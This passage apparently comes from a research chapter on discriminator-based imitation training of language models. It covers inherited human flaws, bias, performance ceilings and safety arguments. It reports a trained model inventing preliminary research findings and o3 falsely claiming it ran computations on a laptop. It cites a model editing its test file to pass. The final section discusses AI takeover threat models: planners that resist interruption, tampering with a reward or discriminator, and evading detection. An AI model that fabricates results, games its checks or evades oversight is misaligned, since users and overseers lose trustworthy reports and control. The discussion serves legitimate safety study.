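Flaws in real human work are more varied than wrong products planted in an answer key. A scientist's summary of a grant proposal may contain a mistake, such as a misremembered drug mechanism. It may exaggerate how well a treatment worked, through bias or misconduct. It may also contain a sentence such as "our preliminary data show that the compound protects mice", which is true when the scientist writes it but false when a model does, because the model has no preliminary data.

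A policy that matched such summaries perfectly would reproduce all of this at the human rate. Researchers have observed a policy inventing findings after training on a discriminator's reward, but the evidence on inherited biases comes from *likelihood training* (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning), which involves no discriminator.

### Preliminary findings that nobody made

Bou and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model received only a proposal's title and an instruction to write something plausible and credible to specialists. The discriminator, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, received the title and one abstract, and its score was again the only task reward. The demonstrations were about 20,000 abstracts of grants funded in the 2026 financial year. The researchers chose recent grants so that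 the abstracts were less likely to be in the models' pretraining data.

As in Damani and colleagues' method, the discriminator also trained on older policy outputs. These and the real abstracts paired with them made up a third of each update. The discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, as one would expect if the policy kept finding features that got past the discriminator until it adapted.

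For the evaluation, people who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD were given a title, the real abstract and a generated one, and had to pick the generated one. Five language models did the same. The table shows how often they wrongly picked the real abstract. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Writer of the generated abstract | Biomedical evaluators fooled | Language models fooled |
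|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after discriminator training | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on the real abstracts | not reported | 4% |

The biomedical evaluators could not tell the trained model's abstracts from real ones. The margin of error on the 55% is nine percentage points, so part of the rise from 44% could be due to chance. The improvement is much clearer in the language models' results, although those models still recognised most of the generated abstracts.

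When Bou and colleagues read a sample of the abstracts, they found that the later ones were more coherently argued. These abstracts presented preliminary findings, a hypothesis drawn from them and experiments that could rule out other explanations. For a title about treating acute kidney injury, the model wrote that the applicants had already built a nanomedicine containing several antioxidants, and that in mice it had worked better than bardoxolone methyl, which the model described as the most advanced kidney-protecting drug in clinical development. For a title about ageing bone marrow, the model reported the discovery that the protein Zfp335 is critical to young blood stem cells, and preliminary data suggesting that the protein is defective in old ones. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators.

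The model may have picked up some of this from papers or older grants. Even so, there were no applicants, and therefore no preliminary data. Bou and colleagues did not count how many abstracts contained invented findings, or test whether those findings were what fooled the evaluators. The instructions were also partly responsible for the invented findings, because they asked for a concrete abstract but supplied no results to put in it. The experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would also invent results for a user who wanted facts.

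The reward nevertheless favors inventing preliminary findings. Suppose 70% of real abstracts report them and 20% of the policy's do. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, a perfect discriminator scores abstracts with findings at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 0.78, and those without at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 0.27. Training therefore makes the policy report findings more often, until it does so 70% of the time. The discriminator sees only the title and the text, where an invented result can look exactly like a measured one. A more knowledgeable discriminator would catch implausible results, but that would mainly teach the policy to invent plausible ones.

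Bou and colleagues suggest giving real research results to both the policy and the discriminator. An abstract that reported anything beyond those results would then differ from what people write, and the discriminator could learn to score it low. The training data would also have to include some proposals with no results yet, so that the discriminator could learn what an honest applicant writes when there are none to report.

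### Sentences that are true only of a person

The problem is older than discriminator training for language models. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully say each of about 900 replies from nine sources of conversation. Their examples of impossible replies include "that movie made me cry". Raters judged nearly every reply about bookings and reservations possible for a machine. They rejected about 20% of replies from Reddit, 30% from conversations in which paid strangers got to know each other, and half of the one-sentence personal descriptions that researchers often use to give chatbots a character. They also rejected about a third of the replies by Blender, a chatbot trained on similar conversations.

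*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced such statements through the training of small open models. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the finished version of OLMo 2 1B described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. When asked whether it was conscious, it usually answered that it was an AI program and was not conscious. Šekrst found that the phrase "as an AI language model" was absent from one pretraining collection and occurred about 0.3 times per billion tokens in another, but more than 2,000 times per billion in the curated dialogues used for fine-tuning. Those dialogues had taught the model to describe itself as an AI when asked about its nature, but this did not carry over to diaries.

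The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst leaves open whether a leading assistant would do the same. There are anecdotes from larger systems. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. According to Futurism, the research organisation Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 explained some made-up outputs by saying it had run the computations on an external MacBook Pro. A programmer could truthfully say that, but nobody has shown that o3 learned it from programmers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation: pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, human details remain wherever later training did not replace them.

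None of these systems learned from a discriminator, and a discriminator reward could make the problem worse. Suppose every demonstrated answer to "What did you do at the weekend?" describes a weekend. A reply explaining that the speaker is a program never appears in the demonstrations, so its density ratio is zero, like that of the robot's slow stack of blocks, and it gets the lowest possible score. Using another model's replies as demonstrations helps with this question but creates a similar problem, because a small model that matched GPT-5-Chat perfectly would falsely tell users that OpenAI had made it.

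### False beliefs and biases in the training text

People also write things that are false no matter who says them. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They called wrong answers that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text "imitative falsehoods". In their tests, larger models were generally less truthful. More recent studies have tried to find out when in training a model acquires human flaws, and from what text.

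Human-like errors of judgement are common in language models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight well-known cognitive biases and found answers consistent with them in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. These results don't show where the biases came from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated this by swapping fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model was fine-tuned on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, three times per set with different random seeds.

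They then measured 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how large an allocation it would choose, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between its answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as the human one, and a negative score means it is in the opposite direction.

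Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data. On a measure of grouping fit that ranges from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. The effect is real, but 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap a good deal.

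The experiment also doesn't isolate human text as the cause, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data. The models didn't simply copy people, either. On one test of *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50, while the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32, the reverse of the human error.

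Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, came closer to the text itself. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and checked which one a model found more probable. For each pair, they also measured how strongly the words are associated in the pretraining text, using *pointwise mutual information*:

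$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v)=\log\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

Here $P(u,v)$ is the probability that the two words occur together, and the denominator is what it would be if the words occurred independently. If "Italy" has a higher PMI with "lazy" than with "diligent", the text favours the stereotype.

At the start of training, the models' preferences were unrelated to these associations. Yahia and colleagues controlled for word frequency and sentence length, and found that the preferences and associations correlated significantly in both model families from step 2,000 onwards. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language skills. Later training changed it little overall. These results are good evidence that the models learn stereotypes from patterns in the text, although a correlation can't rule out other causes.

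All of these results come from likelihood training, sometimes followed by other fine-tuning. They still matter for discriminator rewards because language-model policies start as pretrained models and already have such biases. In theory, the discriminator should move a bias towards the demonstrators' own rate, which could reduce it. Suppose people choose a stereotyped wording 55% of the time and the policy chooses it 62% of the time. A perfect discriminator would score the stereotyped wording 0.47 and the other wording 0.54. That gap is small, and a real discriminator could easily miss it while learning about length or vocabulary, leaving the policy's bias unchanged.

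### Weighting the demonstrations

One remedy is to give better demonstrations more influence. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, introduced two adversarial methods that use *confidence scores*, which describe how good each demonstration is. People need to score only a small portion of the data. In the simpler method, a model learns to predict the missing scores, and each demonstration then counts in proportion to its score. If $c(y)$ is the probability that a demonstration $y$ is a good one, the discriminator in effect compares the policy with

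$$p_{\text{good}}(y)=\frac{c(y)\,p_{\text{human}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}c(y')\,p_{\text{human}}(y')}.$$

Here is what the weighting does to the question that people answer 60/30/10, for three illustrative groups of raters:

| Scores for A / B / wrong answer | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 0, from raters who know the answer | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.3, from raters who are fairly reliable | 64% | 32% | 4% |
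| 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.9, from raters who share the misconception | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Even imprecise scores remove more than half of the mistakes, and Wu and colleagues report that their scores significantly improved imitation. But raters who share the demonstrators' false belief make the result worse. The method depends on an assumption about who is right, as it did with the systematically mistaken coffee lover.

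Researchers have since tried to avoid most of the hand scoring. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) describes a method that learns the weights during training. It repeatedly imitates the weighted demonstrations, measures how good the resulting policy is, and adjusts the weights. The method still needs to be given a partial ranking of the demonstrations by quality. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) describes another method from 2021, which uses the policy's own output as the measure of confidence.

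These methods struggle when good demonstrations are rare. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* notes that most of them need a certain proportion of the demonstrations to be optimal. According to *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), confidence tends to shift towards poor demonstrations when they are the most common. When most people share a misconception, the poor demonstrations are the most common ones.

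For language models, developers more often filter the pretraining text. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their data. Removing Reddit brought the models' gender preferences closer to neutral, but one test showed racial bias rising and another showed it falling. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest had mixed effects too:

| Text collection | Change on the CrowS-Pairs stereotype test | Change on the StereoSet stereotype test |
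|---|---|---|
| Falcon and Common Crawl | +3.70 points | +2.00 points |
| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 points | +1.00 point |

A positive change means the model preferred the stereotype more often. Some of these changes may be noise, since smaller models that differed only in their random seed varied with a standard deviation of about one point. The classifier also wasn't designed to detect stereotypes, and well-written text can contain many of them. A filter aimed at a specific flaw might work better.

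### Using demonstrations as a limit

Weighting still makes the policy match something. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, treat some of the demonstrations as a boundary instead. Their setting has two groups of demonstrators, one safe but often slow and the other fast but sometimes unsafe. If $d$ is the policy's occupancy measure, and $d_{\text{fast}}$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ are those of the two groups, the aim is

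$$\min_d\;\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{fast}})\quad\text{such that } d(s,a)=0 \text{ wherever } d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=0.$$

The policy imitates the fast group but takes only actions that the safe group sometimes takes in the same state. How often the safe group takes them doesn't matter, so the policy doesn't copy that group's slowness. Discriminators estimate both the set of allowed actions and the fast group's behaviour. Seo and colleagues prove that a policy that always stayed within the allowed set would, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region. On a real mobile robot trained from human remote control, the method substantially outperformed the alternatives they tried.

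Careful people define the boundary, so a wrong answer that they give even 1% of the time lies inside it, and the policy may give that answer as often as the other group does. The method therefore works better against dangers that careful people always avoid than against errors that everyone sometimes makes.

### Hiding a flaw or checking for it

Designers can also remove the flawed property from the discriminator's input. If they deleted every sentence about preliminary findings before passing an abstract to the grant discriminator, inventing findings would neither raise nor lower the policy's reward. How often the policy invented them would then depend largely on the starting model's habits. Hiding stereotypes would likewise stop the reward from teaching them, but it wouldn't remove those the model had already learned in pretraining. The experiments with feature maps dealt mostly with length,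 formatting and reasoning traces, so there is little direct evidence on hiding errors or biases.

A verifier removes the mistakes that a test can catch, but it does not distinguish among outputs that pass. A unit test would accept a correct program even if its comments were insulting. For grant abstracts, the verifier would have to compare each claim with the laboratory's records, which requires much the same information as Bou and colleagues' proposal to supply real results.

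### What narrower rewards lose

Developers should not avoid human data even when they can write a test to check the model's output, because human work also contains norms that nobody thought to put into the reward. Damani and colleagues needed the discriminator to make the model rewrite entire programs less often and write fewer ominous stories.

The researchers also tested whether a penalty for drifting from a model fine-tuned on human stories could replace the discriminator, which compares stories with whole human examples. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and the researchers compared the labels with those for human stories. Even the strongest penalty left the stories less like human ones on these features than the discriminator did, and it limited the gains in quality.

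The policy almost never cheated in their arithmetic task, but this is weaker support for the argument because another model produced the demonstrations, so any restraint the policy learned from them came from that model.

A discriminator can teach a norm of this kind because breaking it visibly changes the output, for example by making a program longer or altering a test file. Scientists also have a norm against reporting results they never obtained, and presumably most of the NIH applicants followed it. But an abstract that breaks this norm can read just like one that follows it, so the discriminator rewarded reporting results whether or not anyone had obtained them.

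## Whether performance stops at the human level

A policy that makes mistakes exactly as often as people do also scores exactly as well as they do on average. Let $r(x,y)$ be any score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The policy's expected score is

$$\sum_y p_{\text{policy}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

If a policy gives every answer as often as people do, its average score equals the average human score. The same holds for clarity, humour or any other quality of the output. On the question that people answer 60/30/10, a perfect imitator is right 90% of the time, which is worse than anyone who reliably gets it right. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that an exact imitator of a group never outscores the group's best member if everyone in the group answers the same mix of questions.

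This ceiling applies to the output but not to the speed or cost of producing it, so a policy could match people's work and still produce it a thousand times faster. The ceiling also depends on which work people recorded. Three mathematicians may spend a year on a proof before they publish it. A model that produced proofs of the same quality in an hour would match the published record and outperform all three.

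### The case that imitation is not enough

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that imitation alone has not produced superhuman intelligence in many important areas, and probably can't. One reason is that new theorems and technologies are not in existing human data. Another is that an imitator inherits mistaken ways of thinking. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by testing ideas against the world.

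Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn from *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's effects. A tutoring system's reward could be its students' exam results, for example. Their main example in mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Their phrase "an impenetrable ceiling" refers to rewards based on human ratings, where an agent can't discover a better strategy if the raters don't recognise that it is better.

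By this standard, a discriminator reward is not grounded, because although the policy learns from its own attempts, its score depends on how they compare with recorded human work. A discriminator trained on the physics of 1725 would score quantum mechanics near zero, however well the theory predicted experiments.

According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), imitation learning is not generally meant to produce an agent that outperforms the expert. But Silver and Sutton's claim is about imitation alone, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. To exceed human performance, a developer has to add something to imitation, and in some cases changing how the trained model picks its answers is enough.

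### Cancelling individual mistakes

Suppose 60% of people answer every question correctly and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. A policy that gives each answer as often as people do is right 60% of the time. If it takes the majority of five independent samples, it is right 68% of the time, the same as a majority vote of five independent people. If it always gives the most common answer, it is right 100% of the time.

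The result changes if the mistakes are spread unevenly. Suppose that 80% of people are right on half of the questions and only 40% on the other half, so the average is still 60%:

| How the policy answers | 60% of people right on every question | 80% right on half, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Samples one answer | 60% | 60% |
| Takes the majority of five samples | 68% | 63% |
| Always gives the most common answer | 100% | 50% |

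On the harder half, the sampling policy still gives the right answer 40% of the time, while the policy that always picks the most common answer never does. That second policy avoids mistakes that only a minority makes, but it repeats the majority's mistakes every time.

Developers control this with the *sampling temperature*. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from the distribution it has learned. Lowering the temperature makes likely outputs more likely, just as optimising harder against a frozen log-probability reward does. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, and near zero the model almost always gives its most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling acts as a majority vote among the people who produced the data.

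Researchers used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it imitates. They trained small language models to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models were not given ratings or shown the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on, as the theory predicts.

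Most of the gain came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed games by the first of these models and found that the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many blunders.

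A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. They found that moves in common positions were less varied in the data with the higher rating limit, which supports this explanation but doesn't test it directly. They also stress that their models only removed errors, and that the results are not evidence that such a model could find solutions that a human expert could not.

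Later chess work is consistent with a modest gain. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, describes a model trained on more than a billion games between players rated at least 1800. The model always plays the legal move it considers most likely, and it reached a rating of 1837 against a strength-limited version of the chess program Stockfish. That scale differs from the players' Lichess ratings, so we can't tell whether the model outplays the people it learned from. But Badanin calls it far weaker than a slightly larger model that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves, and so in a sense imitated a source much stronger than any person.

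### Pooling what different people know

Lowering the temperature helps only if the right answer is already the most common one. A model can also outperform the individuals it imitates because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 70%. If each wrote 80% of the recorded answers in their own field, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

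This imitator outscores both people while matching the data exactly, so a discriminator has no basis for penalising it. Its average score equals that of the recorded answers, as the ceiling argument requires, but that average is higher than either person's score on the whole test. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with two people, an exact imitator can beat both only if whoever is better at a question tends to be the one who answers it.

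Several experiments tested different kinds of pooling with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. In one, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but only about 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. In another, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects, and wrote mostly about those subjects. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

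The hardest test required facts from two experts. For example, if the question is where a book's author was born, one expert might know who wrote the book and another where that author was born. The model trained on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. It answered 34% of the new two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which names occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly.

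These experiments are artificial, and Abreu and colleagues note that they don't cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the data had. But they weaken the argument that a model can't go beyond the individual items in its data. A discriminator could still interfere with this kind of combination. Suppose the demonstrations for a two-step question are the answers people actually gave, and nobody knew both facts. The right answer then never appears among the demonstrations, so a perfect discriminator scores it zero. On questions that weren't part of training, the discriminator doesn't score the answers, so it doesn't stop the model from combining what it has learned.

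### Rankings and verifiers

Ranking demonstrations adds information about how to improve on them. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ranked poor demonstrations from worst to best and trained a reward function to give a higher total reward to the better of any two. On Atari games and simulated robot tasks, policies trained to maximise this reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

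Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running 1, 2 and 3 metres, ranked from worst to best. A reward of 1 per metre fits the ranking, and a policy that maximises it will run 10 metres if it can. A discriminator trained on the same demonstrations would score a 10-metre run near zero because none of them contains one. Extrapolating is risky because other rewards may also fit the ranking. If the robot also leaned further forward in the longer runs, a reward for leaning would produce the same ranking, and a policy that maximised it might make the robot fall over.

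Rankings take effort to collect, so some researchers try to estimate quality from the demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise and labels the better data. It significantly outperformed the other methods that had no privileged information, including in a test where only about a tenth of the data was optimal. However, the researchers set one of the method's parameters to match the true share of optimal data, which a user wouldn't normally know.

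The most direct way to remove the ceiling on correctness is to use a verifier. If only correct answers earn a reward, the best policy is right every time, whether 60% or 40% of people are right. Damani and colleagues write that multiplying a verifier's score by a discriminator's can in some cases yield human-like policies with superhuman performance, although their story-writing model still lost most of its comparisons with people's stories.

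The multiplication also limits which correct answers are rewarded. A valid proof gets no reward if it uses a method that no mathematician would think of and a perfect discriminator can detect the method, as with the robot's slow stack of blocks. The combined reward can therefore make a policy use good human methods more reliably than people do, but it doesn't reward the policy for going beyond them.

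### How a discriminator pulls a better model back

A model that is always right is easy to distinguish from people who are right 60% of the time. With a single answer, equally likely to come from either source, the best possible judge can identify the source 70% of the time. With ten answers from the same source, the judge can do so 99.7% of the time, because a person would very rarely get all ten right.

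If the discriminator keeps training, it rewards such a model for making mistakes, as it does the error-free policy in the 60/30/10 example. The change can be slow at first, because reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the policy tries. A policy that errs once in 1,000 answers makes a mistake in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts.

A related method doesn't have this delay. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, in which a language model trains to tell the demonstrations from answers by its own previous version. Its score for an answer is based on how much more probable the answer has become since that version. The new model in effect then becomes the opponent in the next round. Under ideal training, each round changes the model according to

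$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and a larger $\lambda$ means smaller steps. The fraction is the density ratio again, so the model lowers the probability of whatever it does more often than the demonstrators. With $\lambda=2$, a model that starts out 99% right on questions that 60% of people answer correctly falls to 92% after one round, then to 81%, 72% and 66%. Because this method trains directly on the demonstrations, it raises the probability of wrong human answers even if the model never produces them itself.

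The SPIN paper acknowledges that a fixed set of human data imposes a ceiling on performance, and suggests changing the target during training to get past it. In the paper's experiments, the average benchmark score rose by 2.66 percentage points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and later gains shrank towards zero. This pattern is consistent with a ceiling, but limited data or a small model could also produce it. Any ceiling would have been at the level of OpenAI's models rather than the human level, because those models wrote the demonstrations.

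Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation. They point out that the model's answer to some prompts may be as good as the demonstration or partly better, which makes the training signal misleading. To address this, they bound the reward, which made training steadier. But the divergence they minimise is still zero only when the model matches the demonstrations exactly, so bounding the reward weakens the pull towards the demonstrations but leaves the target the same.

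Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on what happens to the discriminator and what it receives. The table shows where ideal training would end, assuming that everyone who is wrong about a question gives the same answer:

| Reward | If 60% of people are right | If 40% of people are right |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator that keeps training and detects mistakes | 60% | 40% |
| Frozen human log-probability, fully optimised | 100% | 0% |
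| Discriminator that can't detect mistakes | Set by other influences, such as the starting model | The same |
| Verifier, with or without a discriminator | 100% | 100% |

A better discriminator makes the ceiling stricter because it detects more of the ways the policy outperforms people. The ceiling depends just as much on the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues' multiplication policy could approach perfect accuracy against a live discriminator because every reference answer was correct. The ceiling also applies only during training, so a developer can train a policy to match people exactly and then run it at a low temperature, with no discriminator to correct it.

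### Aiming for the human level on purpose

Some researchers want a model to stop at the human level because a reward may no longer measure quality beyond it. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model for continuing Wikipedia articles with text to which a frozen copy of the model assigned high probability. The trained model's text became more probable than the human text, but it was repetitive and unnatural. The most probable answer to a short question may be the best one, but a long text chosen the same way can be one that nobody would write.

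Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration, rewards the model for getting the same score as a human demonstration. If $R$ is the reward model's score, $y$ the model's output and $y_d$ the demonstration for the same prompt, the new reward is

$$-\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

Scoring above the demonstration lowers the reward as much as scoring below it by the same amount. Unlike a discriminator, this reward doesn't require the output to resemble the demonstration in any other way, so a completely different text with the same score gets the maximum reward.

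For film reviews, the original reward measured how positive a review was. Unrestricted training brought that score close to its maximum, but the naturalness of the writing fell close to zero. Training with the calibrated reward produced positive reviews more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did, with similar naturalness. The usual alternative is to penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, but Rita and colleagues found that small changes in the penalty's strength drastically altered the results.

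On summaries of Reddit posts, stopping at the human level had no obvious benefit. The demonstrations scored 4.14 on average, the calibrated model 4.17 and the unrestricted model 5.64. A language model rated the two models' summaries about equally successful and natural. Rita and colleagues think the reward model may have been good enough to withstand the extra optimisation.

The summaries also show that calibration limits only what the designers measure. The calibrated model matched the human score but wrote 138 tokens on average, compared with 40 for people. After the researchers added length as a second score to match, the average fell to 39.

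Even a measured quality may not stay at the human level if its score can only be 0 or 1. Suppose $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, 60% of the demonstrations are correct, and the policy can't predict which. A correct answer then gets an average reward of −0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, so the best policy always answers correctly. If only 40% of the demonstrations are correct, the best policy always answers incorrectly.

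## Whether a model that passes as human has human goals

A model that fixes bugs and makes mistakes exactly as often as people do may be trying to produce working programs, to produce patches that look human, or to achieve an unrelated goal that good patches serve for now. We can't tell which from its scores. This matters most for models capable of serious harm, though some researchers argue that imitating people keeps even those models safe, regardless of what goes on inside them.

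### The case for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. They conclude that an advanced imitation learner would very probably not act this way, because it will probably imitate people well.

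The conclusion covers extinction but not fraud or sabotage, which people do commit. It is also about behaviour, so a model could satisfy it without having human goals. No data support the claim about what people would do with total control, since nobody has had it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the model never taking control.

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about supervised imitation. The part about the training target also applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning to fool a discriminator, because the target is the same. But a discriminator reward reinforces anything the current discriminator overrates, including actions people didn't take, which supervised training never directly reinforces. The policy that wrote almost exclusively about microplastics and oysters had found something that a frozen judge overrated.

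Neither method does much to discourage rare inhuman actions. Suppose a policy matches people except for one action in 1,000, which is easy to recognise as inhuman. With a perfect discriminator, its average reward is 0.49975 instead of 0.5. In supervised training, its loss is only about 0.001 nats above the minimum.

A supervised learner's predictions also have no effect on its training data. In robotics or computer use, the actions of a policy trained by reinforcement learning change what happens next and which rewards it can collect, so training favours policies that plan ahead. A policy that writes text has much less scope for such planning if the discriminator scores the text only once, at the end.

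A capable policy might interfere with the discriminator. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested that a generator has an incentive to take over the world and shut the discriminator off. He then withdrew this claim for existing generative adversarial networks, where the generator learns from gradients and does not model the discriminator as part of the world. The concern applies better to reinforcement learning, because an agent may be able to change its reward by tampering with whatever computes it. The Countdown-Code model did this when it edited its test file, although its reward came from a verifier rather than a discriminator.

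Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation learners with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible. A policy trained only on a discriminator's reward has the imitator's target but the planning agent's training method, so their argument partly applies to it. The argument applies less well to Damani and colleagues' combined method, because its verifier also rewards competence.

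### A planner may be simpler than a person

David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations should learn an approximation of the process behind human decisions. That process involves planning, and the approximation won't be exact, so the model may contain a planner with different aims or limits from a person's. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit.

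A programmer may try to get a program working by the end of the afternoon and then stop. The shorter description "get the program working" leaves out the stopping point. A powerful planner that followed that description might go on to acquire more computers and prevent anyone from interrupting its tests.

Krueger also lists reasons why this may not happen. The approximation may be good enough that its errors are harmless, and designers could restrict the model to exclude planners. People's decisions also depend on information the model may lack, so what it learns could look quite different. He says he is significantly uncertain about how much the issue matters.

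Cohen and Hutter reply that people's recorded actions look nothing like optimal plans for taking over the world. A model that predicted human actions in most contexts and optimal ones in a few would be more complicated than one that predicted human actions in every context. If a small change would turn the wrong planner into the right one, training should make that change because it improves the fit to the data.

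Cohen had given Krueger a similar argument in *Just Imitate Humans?*. A Bayesian predictor would assign some probability to the hypothesis that people are dangerously powerful planners, but their ordinary behaviour would eliminate it almost at once. If people take a certain action half the time and such a planner would take it one time in 100, observing ten of these actions reduces the odds of the planner hypothesis by a factor of about $10^{17}$.

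Krueger called this a very good argument, but he expected neural networks to learn differently. A network might discover planning in a sudden "aha" moment and learn the human limits on it later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. In supervised training, this period seems harmless unless someone deploys the model during it, but a reinforcement learning policy with access to real tools would be acting throughout.

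The Bayesian argument also requires data on which the two planners behave differently. On Damani and colleagues' contest programs, a person and a limitless planner might submit exactly the same fixes, because a contest program offers no opportunity to gain power. If omitting the limits shortens the description by 10 bits, a simplicity prior favours the limitless planner by 1,024 to 1, and training on more of these identical fixes would never change those odds.

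Cohen's reply is therefore more convincing for models trained on a wide range of human behaviour than for those trained on one narrow task. Neither he nor Krueger cites an experiment on the question.

### Would a discriminator catch the difference?

In the comments under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a reader named Jessica argued that a discriminator could catch an imitator with the wrong aims. If the people in the data are *corrigible* (they accept correction) and the imitator is not, its actions will at some point differ from theirs, and the discriminator can detect the difference. Even a fairly simple discriminator should be able to tell that a person who could violently take over the AI laboratory probably wouldn't.

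She added that this depends on the discriminator correctly judging situations outside its training data, and that there may be subtler ways to gain control. To catch those, the discriminator might need access to the imitator's internal states and might have to be at least as capable as the imitator. Ordinary discriminators have no such access, so they can't tell, for instance, whether an imitator's choices use the random numbers supplied to it or a formula whose results only look random.

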